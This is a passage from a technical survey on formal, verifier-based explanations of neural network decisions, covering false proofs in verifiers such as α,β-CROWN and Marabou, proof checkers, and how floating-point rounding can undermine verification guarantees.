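For images, an explanation shows which pixels must stay fixed, but not what about them mattered, such as their brightness, an edge they form, or the absence of a stroke. Wu and colleagues interpret one explanation of a 2 by noting that turning some of its pixels from black to white can change the prediction to 8. This interpretation is sensible, but the formal explanation doesn't establish it. With ε at 5%, no pixel can turn from black to white, so the counterexamples behind the explanation must involve much smaller changes. The same question arises for the film review, where it isn't obvious why a positive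 prediction should depend on the word "movies".

Finally, Marques-Silva defines sufficiency in terms of the classifier's output, without reference to the correct answer. Wu and colleagues could therefore compute explanations for misclassified digits. Similarly, a proof that an applicant's income and debts guaranteed a loan refusal doesn't show that people with such finances fail to repay.

### Errors in the verifier

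The guarantee assumes that the verifier's proofs are correct, but a verifier can have bugs even if the mathematics behind it is sound. It may report a false counterexample, which is easy to detect by running the network on it. If nobody does, the only effect is that the explanation may keep a feature it does not need. A false proof is more serious because it can free a feature that should have stayed fixed, and the remaining features may then not be sufficient for the decision.

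*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for false proofs. The researchers trained 26 small networks to misclassify planted inputs but resist attacks elsewhere nearby. They then discarded the planted inputs that strong attacks could find, which left 206 queries, each with a known but well-hidden counterexample. Any verifier that claimed a proof for one of these queries had to be wrong.

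α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each gave up to 10 false proofs, all on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both relied on a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with an external solver, but the cause is unknown. The 2024 version gave none, though it no longer supported the transformers on which most of the errors had occurred.

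The effect of such a bug on an explanation depends on how the bounds are used. VeriX+ uses auto_LiRPA only to order the pixels for convolutional networks, so wrong bounds could make an explanation larger but not invalid. In FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues use linear bounds to decide which features can safely be freed, so a wrong bound could make the explanation invalid.

Verifiers still make errors. In the main track of the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 queries. NeuralSAT had 94, and a new, unfinished tool had 955. The competition can miss false proofs because it normally detects one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

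Comparing verifiers is a useful check. When two disagree, *DelBugV* (2023) runs the network on the claimed counterexample to see which one is wrong. A second verifier can also recheck in a single call that a finished explanation is sufficient. If it confirms this, earlier mistakes in the search no longer matter for sufficiency. However, it may answer "unknown", or share a library, and so possibly a bug, with the first verifier.

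### Proofs that a simpler program can check

A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate program, the proof checker, can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. Each leaf contains multipliers that combine the linear constraints of that case into a contradiction.

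The proof that {x₂, x₃} is sufficient for the small network at (1, 0, 0) has two leaves, one for each state of the hidden neuron. If the neuron is active, the constraints include

x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 0, x₃ ≤ 0, h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives h + x₃ ≤ 0, but a counterexample requires h + x₃ > 0.5. If the neuron is inactive, h is 0 and the contradiction is immediate. A checker only has to do these sums and confirm that the two leaves cover every case. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

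The checker must itself be reliable. Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes as too weak a foundation. Proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). A checker can be much simpler, and the paper reports the first formally verified checker for neural networks. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check bounds that an external verifier computed.

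Proofs for large networks can be long. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore proves the property for a smaller network and adds a second proof that the smaller network safely represents the original. It produces these proofs only after an ordinary verifier has succeeded. This order would suit explanations well, because the search for one may take hundreds of verifier calls but only the last successful call needs a written proof.

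Another approach is to certify the program that computes the explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that the first work of this kind covered only monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, and left other models to future research.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a checked proof usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. A long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together.

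Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that classify digits normally in some computing environments and get almost every digit wrong in others. Every verifier they tested missed some of these hidden behaviors. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve the problem, because the verifier would still analyze the ideal network rather than the deployed one.

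Rounding errors seem to pose little danger for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified robustness certifier that computes exactly. On three ordinary image networks, rounding caused false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search found no false certificates for test images. After Murray altered the weights of the MNIST network to magnify rounding errors, 24 of 9,549 certified images had a counterexample within the usual radius, although the network's accuracy had hardly changed. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of certified images had one.

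These experiments concern robustness, and explanations may be more vulnerable. Murray attributes the good results on ordinary networks partly to the margin by which most images pass the test. The deletion algorithm probably uses up much of that margin, because it keeps freeing features as long as the proof succeeds.

Rounding also makes it harder to define a counterexample. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraints by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer refutes another tool's proof.

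Murray guards against rounding errors by calculating how far they can move the outputs for any input in the region and requiring a larger margin. The certifier rejected every certificate that the experiments had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input and rejects few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the program. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation in the deployed network, so that a verifier can follow the same steps.

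One can also verify the network's program code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried this with general software verifiers on 912 test problems, allowing 15 minutes for each. Most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. The most successful tool solved 371 problems correctly but gave 121 wrong answers.
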